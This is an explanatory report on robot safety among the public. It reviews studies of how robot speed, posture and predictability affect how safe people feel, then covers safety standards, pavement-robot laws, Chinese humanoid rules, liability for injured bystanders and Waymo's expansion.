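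Agility has kept legs on its robots and has so far relied mostly on separating them from people. A reader who replied to Brooks's essay, apparently on the company's behalf, pointed out that safety rules already accept a work cell for any robot, so a humanoid inside one needs no special treatment. A fall there can damage the robot and its load, but nobody is within reach. The reader also gave 24 months, or late 2027, as a conservative estimate for a version of Digit that could safely leave its cell in an industrial environment. Brooks replied that timelines seem conservative until they turn out not to be. Even if this one holds, Digit would still not be working among the public.

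## What makes people feel safe or unsafe near a robot?

Brooks keeps three metres away from walking humanoids because he knows how much energy a fall would release. Most people who meet a robot don't know its mass or braking distance, so they judge it by how it looks and moves. Researchers use the term perceived safety for how safe a person feels near a robot, as distinct from how likely the robot is to hurt them. People may avoid a harmless robot because they feel unsafe, or feel safe enough to stand where a dangerous robot could fall on them.

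### Measuring a feeling

Researchers usually measure perceived safety with a questionnaire after each encounter. The most common one, part of a set called Godspeed, has three questions. People rate themselves from anxious to relaxed, from agitated to calm, and from surprised to quiescent (at rest). All three are about emotion, so a person who feels calm but thinks the robot could injure them can't report that belief.

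Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, tried to cover both. They define perceived danger as the anticipation of harm from a real or imagined encounter. They wrote 22 questions, asked 340 people to answer them about videos of robots, and found that the questions fell into four groups. The final scale has three questions from each group, which ask:

- how nervous, anxious and stressed the person feels
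- how exposed to injury they are, how severe the injury might be, and how likely the robot is to cause pain
- how menacing, threatening and intimidating the robot is
- how alert, vigilant and cautious the person is

People answer from 1 to 6, and the average is the score. The new scale predicted people's rankings better than Godspeed did, both when 104 people ranked three videos from least to most dangerous and when another 124 ranked them by safety. But answers to the four groups of questions were correlated (0.59 to 0.81), so people don't sharply separate how nervous they feel from how much danger they see.

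Researchers also record what people do, such as how close they let a robot come, how far they swerve and whether they slow down. Behaviour is harder to fake than an answer, but a narrow corridor limits how far anyone can swerve, and people may step aside out of politeness. In some of the experiments below, people's ratings changed but the distance they kept did not.

### Faster robots feel less safe

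The clearest evidence on speed comes from Song, Preuschoff and colleagues, who drove a delivery robot along a corridor at seven speeds, from 1 to 7 mph. Each participant stood beside an open door, stepped through it when the robot felt too close, and then rated comfort and safety from 1 to 7. The paper's main text lists 26 participants for this experiment, but its abstract lists 11.

The table shows some of the average results. The third column is calculated from the first two.

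| Robot's speed | Distance at which people stepped aside | Time left before the robot arrived | Safety rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mph (0.4 m/s) | 1.5 m | 3.3 s | 6.3 |
| 3 mph (1.3 m/s) | 2.4 m | 1.8 s | 5.1 |
| 5 mph (2.2 m/s) | 3.4 m | 1.5 s | 3.3 |
| 7 mph (3.1 m/s) | 4.6 m | 1.5 s | 2.6 |

People stepped aside when the robot was farther away if it was moving faster, but they still left less time before it would have reached them. Song and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results and found that people want, on average, about 0.9 metres plus the distance the robot covers in 1.2 seconds. The researchers suggest that a robot should signal its intentions before it gets that close. Speed explained only about a third of the variation in distance, so many people will want more room than the average.

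People's safety ratings fell by about 0.6 points for each extra mile per hour. The robot's kinetic energy was 49 times as high at 7 mph as at 1 mph. People were right to feel less safe at higher speeds, but ratings on a bounded scale can't show how steeply the danger rises.

People felt safest near the slowest robot, but few preferred that speed. The speed they preferred averaged 3.6 mph, slightly faster than a normal walk, and 5 mph was the most popular choice. Some participants said the slowest robots felt weird or seemed to be malfunctioning.

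Song and colleagues also showed people videos of the same robot. Viewers pressed a button to step aside when the robot was two to three and a half times as far away as in the live test. The comparison isn't exact, because the camera moved towards the robot while the live participants stood still. But the difference is a reason for caution about the many experiments that rely on videos or pictures.

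### Three more tests of speed

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers in Taiwan walk along a 3.2-metre-wide corridor towards an oncoming robot, which steered around them. A hidden operator controlled the robot, though the volunteers thought it was autonomous. Each volunteer met it five times, half of them at 1.4 m/s, a walking pace, and the other half at 2.8 m/s. Average comfort was 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one, a gap of about half a standard deviation.

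The difference was statistically significant, but the test seems to have treated all 158 usable trials as independent, although each person contributed about five. With only 16 people at each speed, a few nervous volunteers in one group could explain part of the gap. The volunteers also trusted robots more than most people do.

Molan and colleagues tested their new scale by varying the walking speed of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Spot took a screwdriver from a board, walked towards the participant and dropped it about a metre in front of them. The 21 participants gave an average danger score of 2.09 out of 6 when Spot walked at 0.5 m/s and 2.37 when it walked at 2 m/s.

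The third test is a US government study, *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*. Haney, Ammons and Choi recruited 56 adults who had worked in places such as warehouses, factories and stockrooms. In virtual reality, participants took a box from a shelf and loaded it onto a virtual robot that approached them at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 m/s.

The robot's speed did not affect participants' fear or surprise when they walked straight down the aisle. When they had to walk around the end of a shelf, which hid the robot for part of the way, their fear rating was 1.29 on a scale of 1 to 6 with the fastest robot and 1.05 with the slowest. Haney and colleagues think visibility explains this. Trust on the curved path was highest at the middle speed, because participants found the robot less reliable and consistent when it was very slow or very fast.

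The last column below gives the change as a share of the full rating scale, so that readers can compare the experiments. The row for Song and colleagues uses the two speeds closest to those in the Taiwanese corridor.

| Experiment | Speeds | What people rated | Slow | Fast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, in person | 1.3 and 2.7 m/s | Comfort, 1–7 | 5.31 | 3.27 | 34% |
| Jafari and colleagues | 1.4 and 2.8 m/s | Comfort, 1–5 | 4.04 | 3.56 | 12% |
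| Molan and colleagues | 0.5 and 2 m/s | Danger, 1–6 | 2.09 | 2.37 | 6% |
| Haney and colleagues, curved path | 0.5 and 1.5 m/s | Fear, 1–6 | 1.05 | 1.29 | 5% |

All four results go in the same direction, but the effect is much larger in the first. In that study, the robot drove straight at a person who was standing still, and everybody saw all seven speeds and could compare them. In the second, the robot steered away. Molan and colleagues told their participants about the precautions that would stop Spot from reaching them, and a virtual robot can't hit anyone. Speed probably matters most when a real robot is coming straight at somebody who isn't sure it will stop.

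The wider literature is less consistent. Haney and colleagues list studies in which people trusted a robot more or let it come closer when it approached more slowly, and others in which speed did not affect comfort or distance.

### Time to collision and smoothness

Speed and distance both matter. Projected time to collision combines them by dividing the distance between the robot and the person by the speed at which they are approaching each other. If they are three metres apart and approaching at 3 m/s, the projected time is one second. In the Taiwanese corridor, comfort was more closely related to the shortest projected time during the encounter than to speed or distance alone, although all three relationships were moderate.

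Jafari and colleagues then built a rule that predicts whether a person is comfortable, meaning a rating of 4 or 5. It gives points for speed, distance, time to collision and the curve of the robot's path. 78% of walkers were comfortable when the rule predicted comfort, compared with 49% when it didn't. The team wants robots to use the rule when they choose a route.

The rule was right in 96 of the 145 trials with complete data, but always guessing that the walker was comfortable would have been right in 95. The researchers also tested the rule on the same trials they had used to design it, which usually makes a rule look better than it is. It may help a robot choose between two paths, but a robot can't use it to determine whether a particular person is at ease.

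*Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) covers another part of the same team's experiment. The 32 volunteers also met the robot when it was driving itself, using two different programs. One steered away more strongly as the distance to a person shrank, and the other as the time to collision shrank. The second kept about a metre from people, compared with 73 centimetres for the first, and its median comfort rating was 4 rather than 3.

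But people were even more comfortable when a human operator drove the robot at 1.4 m/s. This is surprising because the better program drove more slowly, left more time before a collision and kept almost the same distance. The researchers think the reason is smoothness, which volunteers rated at a median of 5 for the operator and 4 for the program. The operator's robot also held a constant speed, so it may have been easier to anticipate.

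### What people infer about weight and balance

People can see a robot's speed, but they have to guess its mass and centre of gravity from its size, height, posture and gait.

There is little direct evidence on this, only a few results on height and posture and some remarks by individual participants. None of the experiments here changed a robot's weight or centre of gravity and asked people how they felt. None compared legs with wheels on otherwise similar robots, or was designed to measure the fear that a robot might fall.

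Haney and colleagues made a robot 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres tall by putting a cart with one, two or three shelves on the same low base, about half a metre wide. Participants were no more afraid of the tall robot than of the short one, but they found it more tiring to load because they had to lift the box higher.

This doesn't settle the question, because the shelf was virtual and couldn't fall on anyone. Haney and colleagues cite two earlier studies with physical robots in which people felt less safe when a taller robot approached. They suggest that their own participants may have felt less threatened because they were working with the robot or knew it wasn't real.

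In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) tested posture by having Spot move in two styles, which they called "dominant" (trotting on straight legs with its arm raised) and "submissive" (crawling on bent legs with its arm folded away). Each of 21 participants met the robot 32 times, either head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide or where two paths crossed. The robot never moved faster than 0.5 m/s.

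Participants rated the lowered robot 3.5 out of 5 for safety and the raised one 3.2. They kept the same distance from both. The robot's legs, gait and arm all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered or whether height alone would have had the same effect.

A crouching robot is harder to tip and has less far to fall, so the participants had good reason to feel safer near it. But their comments were mostly about intimidation. One said the raised robot's head was level with their eyes, although Spot has no head and the participant was describing the gripper at the end of its arm. Another found the crouch more worrying because it made the robot look like an animal about to pounce. Only a few remarks were about balance. One participant felt less comfortable near the robot after it seemed to stumble, and another called the lowered version more stable.

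### A delivery robot and a humanoid on a Seoul street

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, compared a wheeled robot with a two-legged one using only pictures. For *Robots in the City*, they used an AI model to turn photographs of three Seoul streets into day and midnight scenes with a small delivery robot, a humanoid or no robot. They then showed 25 people pairs of images of the same street at the same time of day and asked which looked safer.

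| Comparison | By day | At night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street with delivery robot chosen over empty street | 51% | 68% | 59% |
| Street with humanoid chosen over empty street | 19% | 37% | 28% |

"Empty" here means without a robot, since most of the pictures included pedestrians. When choosing between the two robots, people chose the humanoid 24% of the time.

The 59% is weak evidence that a delivery robot makes a street feel safer. It comes from 150 choices, with each person making six. The margin of error would be about eight percentage points if the choices were independent, but it is probably wider because each person made several, so an even split is hard to rule out. The choices were almost exactly even by day. The preference appeared only at night, when several people said that a robot gave them something to rely on or that its light was reassuring.

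The result for the humanoid is firmer, because 28% is far from half. Before they chose, respondents had read that the humanoid patrols the street for security and helps pedestrians. This description probably made it seem safer than it would have with no explanation, but most respondents still preferred the street without it.

The images can't show why, because the humanoid differed from the delivery robot in size, shape, legs and stated purpose. People described the humanoid as unfamiliar, and some worried about a malfunction. One man in his thirties mentioned videos in which a falling humanoid moves "like a seizure". His comment is the clearest sign in these studies that people fear a robot losing its balance, but it comes from only one person.

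The study has other limits. The robots didn't move, so people couldn't react to speed, smoothness or noise. Respondents had to choose one image, so the percentages don't show how strongly people felt. The respondents were all in their twenties, thirties or fifties, which leaves out children and the old people for whom a fall is most dangerous.

Jang and colleagues also gave the task to two AI models, each simulating 500 invented people. Like the human respondents, the models chose robots more often at night. But when the invented people were matched to the real ones by age and sex, one model chose the humanoid over the delivery robot only 4% of the time and the other only 7%. The models are therefore a poor substitute for asking people.

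### Knowing what the robot will do next

Warehouse workers care a great deal about how a robot moves. In Fraune and Knepper's studies at Amazon, 16 workers walked around a prototype and said aloud what they noticed. The test was about its lights, but the workers commented on its motion twice as often as on safety and four times as often as on any other feature.

In a focus group, 24 workers said they wanted robots to stay 3 to 4.5 metres away. That is impossible when a worker and a robot have to pass each other in a walkway less than two metres wide. The same workers also wanted a robot near them to move at a slow walking pace, keep to a straight line, give way to whoever had the heavier load, and show where it was going with something like a car's indicators. If people know which way a robot will go, they can probably tolerate it much closer.

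A robot's own safety system can make people feel less safe. Fraune and Knepper point out that an emergency stop overrides any considerate movement the designers had planned. The stop makes a collision less likely, but it also surprises people nearby. Workers were generally comfortable unless they thought the robot might stop or reverse suddenly.

Hashimoto and colleagues heard similar complaints about Spot. It sometimes kept walking and sometimes stopped, which one participant thought might scare people. They also cite an experiment in which people kept further from a four-legged robot when it stood still, because they couldn't tell what it would do next. Standing still is the safest thing most wheeled robots can do, but it doesn't always make people feel safe.

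Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, studied a robot that carries casualties to an ambulance. Of their 61 participants, 31 played casualties and rode on the robot while the others watched as bystanders. In both groups, people who found the robot more predictable also tended to score higher on a safety index, with correlations of about 0.5. These correlations don't show whether predictability made people feel safer or the reverse, and the researchers had fitted the index partly to people's own ratings of safety. The bystanders felt safer than the casualties, at 5.5 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale.

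A robot that is better at predicting people's movements isn't necessarily easier for people to predict. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) tested a robot programmed to look two seconds ahead and react to where a pedestrian would be. The ten participants, all men, did not rate it significantly differently from a version without prediction.

### Does familiarity help?

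Evidence is mixed on whether people relax around robots once they have met a few. In the experiment with Spot, the 11 people who had already met the robot in person rated it slightly less safe than the 10 who had seen only photographs or videos of it, at 3.3 against 3.5. Hashimoto and colleagues had expected the opposite. The difference is small and the groups are tiny, but promotional videos may well make a robot look steadier than it is in a narrow corridor.

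Song and colleagues found no effect from experience with robots or from owning a pet, which earlier researchers had linked to standing closer. In the Taiwanese corridor, comfort didn't change reliably over five encounters. In the virtual warehouse, surprise fell over the trials but fear did not, perhaps because fear scores were already near the minimum.

Pandey and colleagues report that people who rode on their robot felt less safe the second time, but this conclusion looks doubtful. It rests on a safety index that combines distance and speed with one fixed setting for each person, so a fall in the index between trials seems to reflect how the robot moved rather than how safe the riders felt. The riders' own safety ratings rose from 3.6 to 4.1 out of 5.

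None of these experiments lasted long enough to resemble a job. Fraune and Knepper note that most studies take less than an hour, while warehouse employees may work near robots all day for years and can't easily leave if they dislike them. People on a pavement can walk away, but they may meet the robot only once, so nobody can train them and they have little time to learn how it behaves.

### Feeling safe and being safe

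People's feelings of safety and the physics agree best on speed. In the delivery-robot experiment, the average safety rating dropped to about the middle of the scale at 4 mph, or 1.8 m/s. Paez-Granados and Billard's crash tests suggest keeping the robot's speed relative to the person below 1.5 m/s. The two speeds are close when the person is standing still.

Comfort and crash safety are further apart when the person is walking. A person walking at 1.4 m/s towards a robot moving at 2.8 m/s approaches it at 4.2 m/s, nearly three times the crash-test limit. Volunteers in the Taiwanese corridor rated that encounter above the midpoint for comfort. They were presumably judging the robot on its record of steering around them, not on what would happen if the steering failed.

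People also make assumptions about a robot's abilities based on how it moves. When one of Amazon's prototypes stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, a worker concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, without knowing whether its sensors could detect people. One of Hashimoto's participants assumed that the crouching Spot would notice people in time because it looked cautious, although both versions had the same obstacle settings.

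Such mistakes can make people careless. Molan and colleagues give an example from driving, where crash rates rose after new drivers trained to handle skids, perhaps because the training made them overconfident. A robot designer could accidentally cause the same problem. Rounded covers, a low body and smooth movements would probably make a 200-kilogram robot feel harmless, yet it could still crush somebody against a wall.

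Too much fear can also cause harm. Molan and colleagues imagine a home robot that cuts up food for an old person and moves the knife too quickly. Even if the robot never touches anyone, the person may refuse its help or live with constant stress. Fear can cause accidents too. Haney and colleagues warn that a sudden change in a person's movement near a robot can make a collision more likely or more forceful. On a pavement, somebody avoiding a robot might jump in front of a bicycle.

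Experiments can't fully measure either kind of mistake, because researchers aren't allowed to put volunteers in real danger. Participants know this, which probably lowers their fear. Their ratings are most useful for comparing one speed or posture with another. They are much less useful for predicting how a stranger would feel or act if a full-size humanoid began to lose its balance nearby.

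## What do safety rules allow where the public is present?

Passersby can't test a robot's brakes or balance, so they depend on precautions that its maker, its operator and the authorities have taken. Factories have established safety methods, but most of them rely on control over the workplace, and only some work on a street.

### How a workplace accepts a robot

Engineers start with a risk assessment. They list the ways the robot could hurt somebody and estimate how likely and how serious each one is. To reduce the worst risks, they first change the design, for example by limiting the robot's speed. Next they add guards, such as a fence with a switch on its gate. Last, they use warnings, instructions and training to deal with the danger that remains. They repeat the assessment after each change, because a precaution can create a new danger, such as a fence that can trap a technician inside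 with the robot.

The manufacturer of a robot arm can do only part of the work of making it safe. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has one part for the arm and another for the installation. In its summary of the first part, ISO (2025) treats the robot as "an incomplete machine". An arm on its own has no tool, load or job, and the danger depends on all three. The second part covers building the arm into a working cell, from design and commissioning to maintenance and dismantling (ISO, 2025).

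The US standards for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, are mainly for structured and semi-structured workplaces where people have been trained in how to behave near the robots. They divide responsibility among the manufacturer, the integrator and the user. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the manufacturer must document the environment in which the robot operates with acceptable risk. The integrator then adapts the robot to a particular site, and the user, usually the employer, keeps it safe there. The part for users came out only in 2026.

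| Precaution | In a workplace | On a street |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Engineers know the site, the job and the staff | Nobody can list everyone who may pass or everything they may do |
| Safer design | Possible | Possible |
| Guards | Fences, gates and marked zones | A fence would block the pavement |
| Information | Training, signs and supervision | A label or a light, which a small child may not understand |
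| Control of entry | The employer decides | Nobody decides |

On a street, safety therefore has to come almost entirely from the robot's design, which helps explain why laws for pavement robots focus on weight and speed.

A robot can be legal even if no safety standard covers it, because most standards are voluntary. The law requires a safe machine or a safe workplace, and following a recognised standard is the easiest way for a company to show that it has met that duty. Without one, the company has to make the whole safety case itself, and customers and insurers may not accept it.

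### What each standard covers

| Standard | Machines | Places | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robot arms | Industrial environments | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless trucks | Prepared operating zones | Current edition from 2023 |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other mobile robots that stay upright without power | Industrial environments | Working draft |
| ISO 25785-1 | Actively balanced robots | Industrial environments | Committee draft in June 2026 |
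| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Homes, shops and other non-industrial places | 2014 edition, with a revision awaiting approval in June 2026 |

ISO 10218 excludes service robots in places "where the public can have access", as well as consumer products. The same arm can therefore fall outside the standard if it is put to a different use. *工业机械臂进景区，有风险* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper People's Daily (人民日报), describes tourist sites that use industrial arms to carry visitors for rides, shows and photographs. In a car plant, the safest arrangement is to keep people away from the arm, which is impossible when the arm is carrying them.

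Safety standards for driverless trucks have excluded public settings for nearly 30 years. *Safety of industrial trucks*, a 1997 standard from CEN, the European standards committee, did not cover areas "open to persons unaware of the hazards". Its successor, ISO 3691-4, does not cover the extra hazards of public zones and public roads. According to the Austrian Standards summary, the condition of the operating zone also strongly affects safety. Preparing the floor and aisles is therefore part of making the truck safe.

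None of these standards suited robots that fall over when the power fails. A 2025 proposal, which the British trade association MTA circulated for comment, listed the gaps. ISO 3691-4 excludes such robots, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial use. According to the proposal, companies were already using these robots.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO had started consulting its committee on the draft by June 2026, and it normally then releases a draft for public comment and holds further votes. Novanta, a components company that takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to publication in about mid-2028.

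Even then, the standard won't cover a humanoid that greets shoppers, because it applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a person, so it won't cover a fully teleoperated humanoid even in a factory. A second part, on installing these robots for particular jobs, is to follow.

### How Digit can work in the meantime

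The United States has no federal workplace rule specific to robots, but employers have a general duty to protect staff from recognised serious hazards. A work cell is a familiar way to do that, so Agility's Digit robot needs no special permission to work inside one.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 may also have made this easier. Akshay Chalana wrote in a comment under The Robot Report's article on the revision that the old edition excluded every robot on a mobile platform, while the new one excludes only the hazards of the platform's movement. On this reading, engineers can use ISO 10218 for Digit's arms but have to assess falls and collisions separately.

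The fence also protects people from most of those hazards, provided it stands farther away than the robot can reach when it falls. When someone opens the gate, the safety system can't simply cut the power, so the robot needs time to sit or settle before a person can get close.

Digit could be ready to leave its cell by late 2027, according to an estimate apparently made on Agility's behalf. ISO 25785-1 would then still be about half a year from completion. Agility wouldn't have to wait for the standard, but it would have to persuade each customer without being able to cite it.

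### The standard for robots among people

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for robots outside industry and medicine. The 2014 edition covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, devices that assist a person's body, and machines that carry people. Salvini and colleagues criticised it for not adequately protecting people in public spaces. The criticism seems fair, because passers-by, unlike the user of a personal care robot, haven't chosen to be near the robot, may not have had a chance to learn how it behaves, and may be looking at a phone.

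The revision has a wider scope. ISO says it covers service robots in personal, professional and commercial use and sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people. ISO registered the final draft for approval on 24 July 2025, but approval was still pending in June 2026.

CEN's draft standard *prEN ISO 13482* (2024) may not settle much for pavements. According to its German summary, it sets no requirements for robots taking part in road traffic, so a delivery robot would need other rules at least when it crossed a road. The gap may be larger in countries whose traffic law also covers pavements.

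ISO is also drafting a common safety standard for both families of robots. In the draft's scope, ISO notes that service robots can be used by or around people of "any age or ability". Their designers therefore have to allow for a toddler or somebody who can't see the robot.

### The gaps the IEEE group found

The IEEE study group led by Aaron Prather spent 18 months looking for gaps in the rules for humanoids. Prather and Keller found three main ones. There is no shared way to classify the robots, no agreed way to measure their stability, and too little guidance on how they should behave around people.

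A safety rule has to specify which machines it applies to. "Humanoid" is a poor category because it could include both a stationary robot with a face and a heavy one that walks. The group suggests classifying all robots by what they can do (such as whether they stay upright without power), how they behave, and where they work.

The report also compares uses, based on specialists' judgements rather than accident rates. Existing standards can manage most warehouse risks, though crowded aisles and handovers need more guidance. At a reception desk the physical risks are modest, and the larger worry is that visitors will trust the robot too much. Outdoor delivery has the most severe combination of risks, with unstable ground, bad weather, unpredictable people and cyberattacks. Care for old and disabled people is among the highest-stakes uses because the robot has to touch and support the person.

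In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather proposes dividing the work of closing the stability gap. Bodies such as ASTM, IEEE and the US measurement institute NIST would decide how to measure balance, while ISO and ANSI would set rules for what a robot must do when it becomes unstable. The measurements have to come first because a committee needs a test before it can set a pass mark.

### Weight and speed on the pavement

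Some legislatures have written rules for small delivery robots without waiting for an international standard. The table gives the limits as first passed. The last column is calculated for an empty robot at both limits.

| Place and year | Weight without cargo | Top speed on pavements | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2017 | 50 lb (23 kg) | 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | About 230 J |
| Washington State, 2019 | 120 lb (54 kg) | 6 mph (2.7 m/s) | About 200 J |
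| Pennsylvania, 2020 | 550 lb (249 kg) | 12 mph (5.4 m/s) | About 3,600 J |
| Japan, 2023 | Size limit instead: 120 cm long, 70 cm wide, 120 cm high | 6 km/h (1.7 m/s) | Depends on the robot |

Virginia and Washington set very different limits, but the energies they allow are similar. Pennsylvania allows about 18 times as much energy as Washington, and more than 700 times the European limit for a household robot mower. Pennsylvania's top speed is also more than three times the 1.5 m/s limit suggested by Paez-Granados and Billard's crash tests.

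These limits are maximums, and a sensible operator would slow down near people. But the differences between them are too large to reflect different findings about injury. Japan's limits follow the physics most closely, since they hold the robot to about a brisk walking pace and cap its height, which also restricts how high its centre of gravity can be.

European Union law separates the sale of a robot from its use. The Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, covers machines for consumers as well as employers, so it also applies to robots outside factories. It requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact with the machine and psychological stress from interacting with it. National traffic law still determines whether a robot may use a pavement.

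A manufacturer that follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has listed for this purpose, is presumed to meet the matching parts of the regulation. *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), an entry from Serbia's standards body, ISS, links the future standard for balancing robots to the regulation. The standard can't provide that presumption until ISO finishes it and the EU lists it, which will probably be more than a year after the regulation takes effect.

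### China's new rules for humanoids

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, according to the newspaper 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026). They include minimum performance levels, such as a 90% success rate when one arm grasps a rigid object, and a suggested top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. The newspaper calls this speed both a suggestion and a safety red line, so it isn't clear how binding it will be.

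A 70-kilogram humanoid moving at the 0.5 m/s speed limit has about 9 joules of kinetic energy, but it can have up to 620 joules if it falls, so the limit addresses the smaller danger.

Mandatory standards may follow. On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry proposed nine of them, with public comment open from 3 to 9 December (工业和信息化部, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). One covers electrical safety, and *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) also lists mechanical safety and ethical design. The ethics standard is for settings such as home care, childcare and public services. A robot would need a unique code that nobody can alter, and would have to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. So far these are only plans to write the standards.

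The science ministry's separate guidelines, from 30 November, apply to research and development. They say robots should carry clear markers that identify them as robots, and people should keep oversight of them, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). An earlier industry ministry draft aims for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the draft's industrial requirements are for structured and semi-structured settings, so the usual order of more controlled settings first appears even in a country eager to put humanoids in public.

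A planning document that Shanghai released on 4 December sets out four levels of robot access to places, L1 to L4, based on how closely robots come into contact with people and how much space they share. According to 戚 (2026), in *机器人进街巷 城市空间怎么改 上海首次发布城市空间营造实践成果*, the document also recommends level floors, gentle ramps, paving that doesn't reflect light, and marked working areas based on a robot's reach and safe distance. A public place built this way would have some of the controls that an employer provides in a warehouse, but the city would not train the people there or control who enters.

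### Who is liable when a bystander is hurt?

In most rich countries, an injured worker can claim on the employer's accident insurance without proving that anyone was careless. A passer-by injured by a robot first has to work out whom to claim against, because the manufacturer, the company operating the robot, the owner of the place and a remote operator may all be partly responsible.

New European Union liability rules cover products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume the defect, the causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

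A humanoid's fall can still be hard for a court to judge, because every part may have worked as designed. The court would then have to decide whether a robot that can't withstand an ordinary bump is defective. An accepted balance test would give it a standard for that decision.

Some laws on pavement robots aim to ensure that operators can pay for harm the robots cause. Washington State's 2019 law, for example, requires operators to carry at least $100,000 in liability insurance.

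China has general safety and liability rules but few specific to robots in public places. Its Civil Code makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products and requires shopping centres and event organisers to take reasonable precautions for visitors' safety. But Fang Bin of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications told Beijing Daily that the industry has no specific definition of safety and liability for these robots.

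*机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当* (母, 2026) describes a dancing robot that fell towards the audience in a Hunan shopping centre and cut the nose of a woman shielding her four-year-old daughter. She said there was no solid barrier and no safety officer stepped in. Many such robots come from rental companies, which adds another party to any claim. Since August, a Beijing development zone has run a trial approval scheme for robot shows that checks the company, the robot and how the event is run, and requires registered safety officers.

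### Do the rules hold robots back?

Prather and Keller argue that without clear, consistent guidelines, humanoids will remain "limited to tightly controlled environments". Manufacturers need a way to prove that a robot is safe, and customers need a reason to believe them. Their group has an interest in this conclusion, since its members write standards, but the argument fits Digit well, because a customer may accept that the robot can do the job and still have no agreed way to judge whether it is safe outside its cell.

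Elsewhere, though, robots have been put to use before standards were in place. Husqvarna launched its robot mower about 20 years before the 2015 European standard for such machines. *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通* (赵 and 何, 2026) reports that robots were directing traffic in more than 20 Chinese cities by August 2026. None of the new humanoid standards had taken effect by then.

The other explanation is that the rules lag because nobody yet knows how to make these machines safe among strangers, or how to prove that they are safe. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards were adapting more slowly than the technology. That finding fits either explanation, since a committee can be slow because of its procedures or because it has no reliable methods to put in a standard.

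China's rules are loose, yet its traffic robots mostly gesture, talk and spot riders without helmets. When a 1.8-metre humanoid joined the police at a Hangzhou crossing in October 2026, staff spent half an hour setting it up and an employee controlled it as it walked across (王, 2026, *“你已越线，请退后”西湖景区来了人形机器人*). If rules were the main obstacle, one would expect robots there to do more useful work with less help.

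For humanoids, then, the lack of safe and capable machines is probably the bigger obstacle, and the missing standards mainly slow down cautious companies in countries where an injury is expensive. Rules matter more for small wheeled robots, which can already stop safely. A 35-kilogram delivery robot was too heavy for Virginia's pavements under the 2017 limit but well within Washington's 2019 limit for much the same kind of pavement.

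## What has happened to robots on streets and pavements?

The street robots that have progressed furthest are Waymo's driverless taxis, which weigh about two tonnes each. By comparison, lawmakers have argued over whether a delivery robot may weigh 23 or 54 kilograms. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. It reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

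### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo first has people drive its cars along the streets while lasers and cameras record the kerbs, lanes, signs and crossings. The resulting map gives the software the layout of the street, so on later trips the live sensors mostly have to detect what has changed and what is moving. Next, the software drives with an employee in the driver's seat, ready to take over. When the company is satisfied, it removes the employee, usually carries its own staff for a while, and then opens the service to the public.

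Tens of thousands of people had signed up for Waymo's service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before rides opened in September, and Waymo let them in gradually (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The service area also starts small. The table below shows some of Bloomberg's estimates, as given in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* The last column is calculated from them and is rough, since many of the figures are minimums.

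| Area | Cars | Service area | Cars per 100 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | More than 1,200 | More than 860 km² | About 140 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 310 km² | About 290 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | More than 900 km² | About 55 |
| Nashville | More than 100 | 155 km² | About 65 |
| Houston | More than 50 | 130 km² | About 40 |

When the software can't determine what to do, for example at a half-closed road, the car sends its camera views and a question to remote staff, who answer it or suggest a path. The car still does the steering and braking. This is safer at speed than teleoperation, in which a person drives the car remotely, because with a half-second delay on the phone network, a car doing 30 mph would travel nearly seven metres before it responded.

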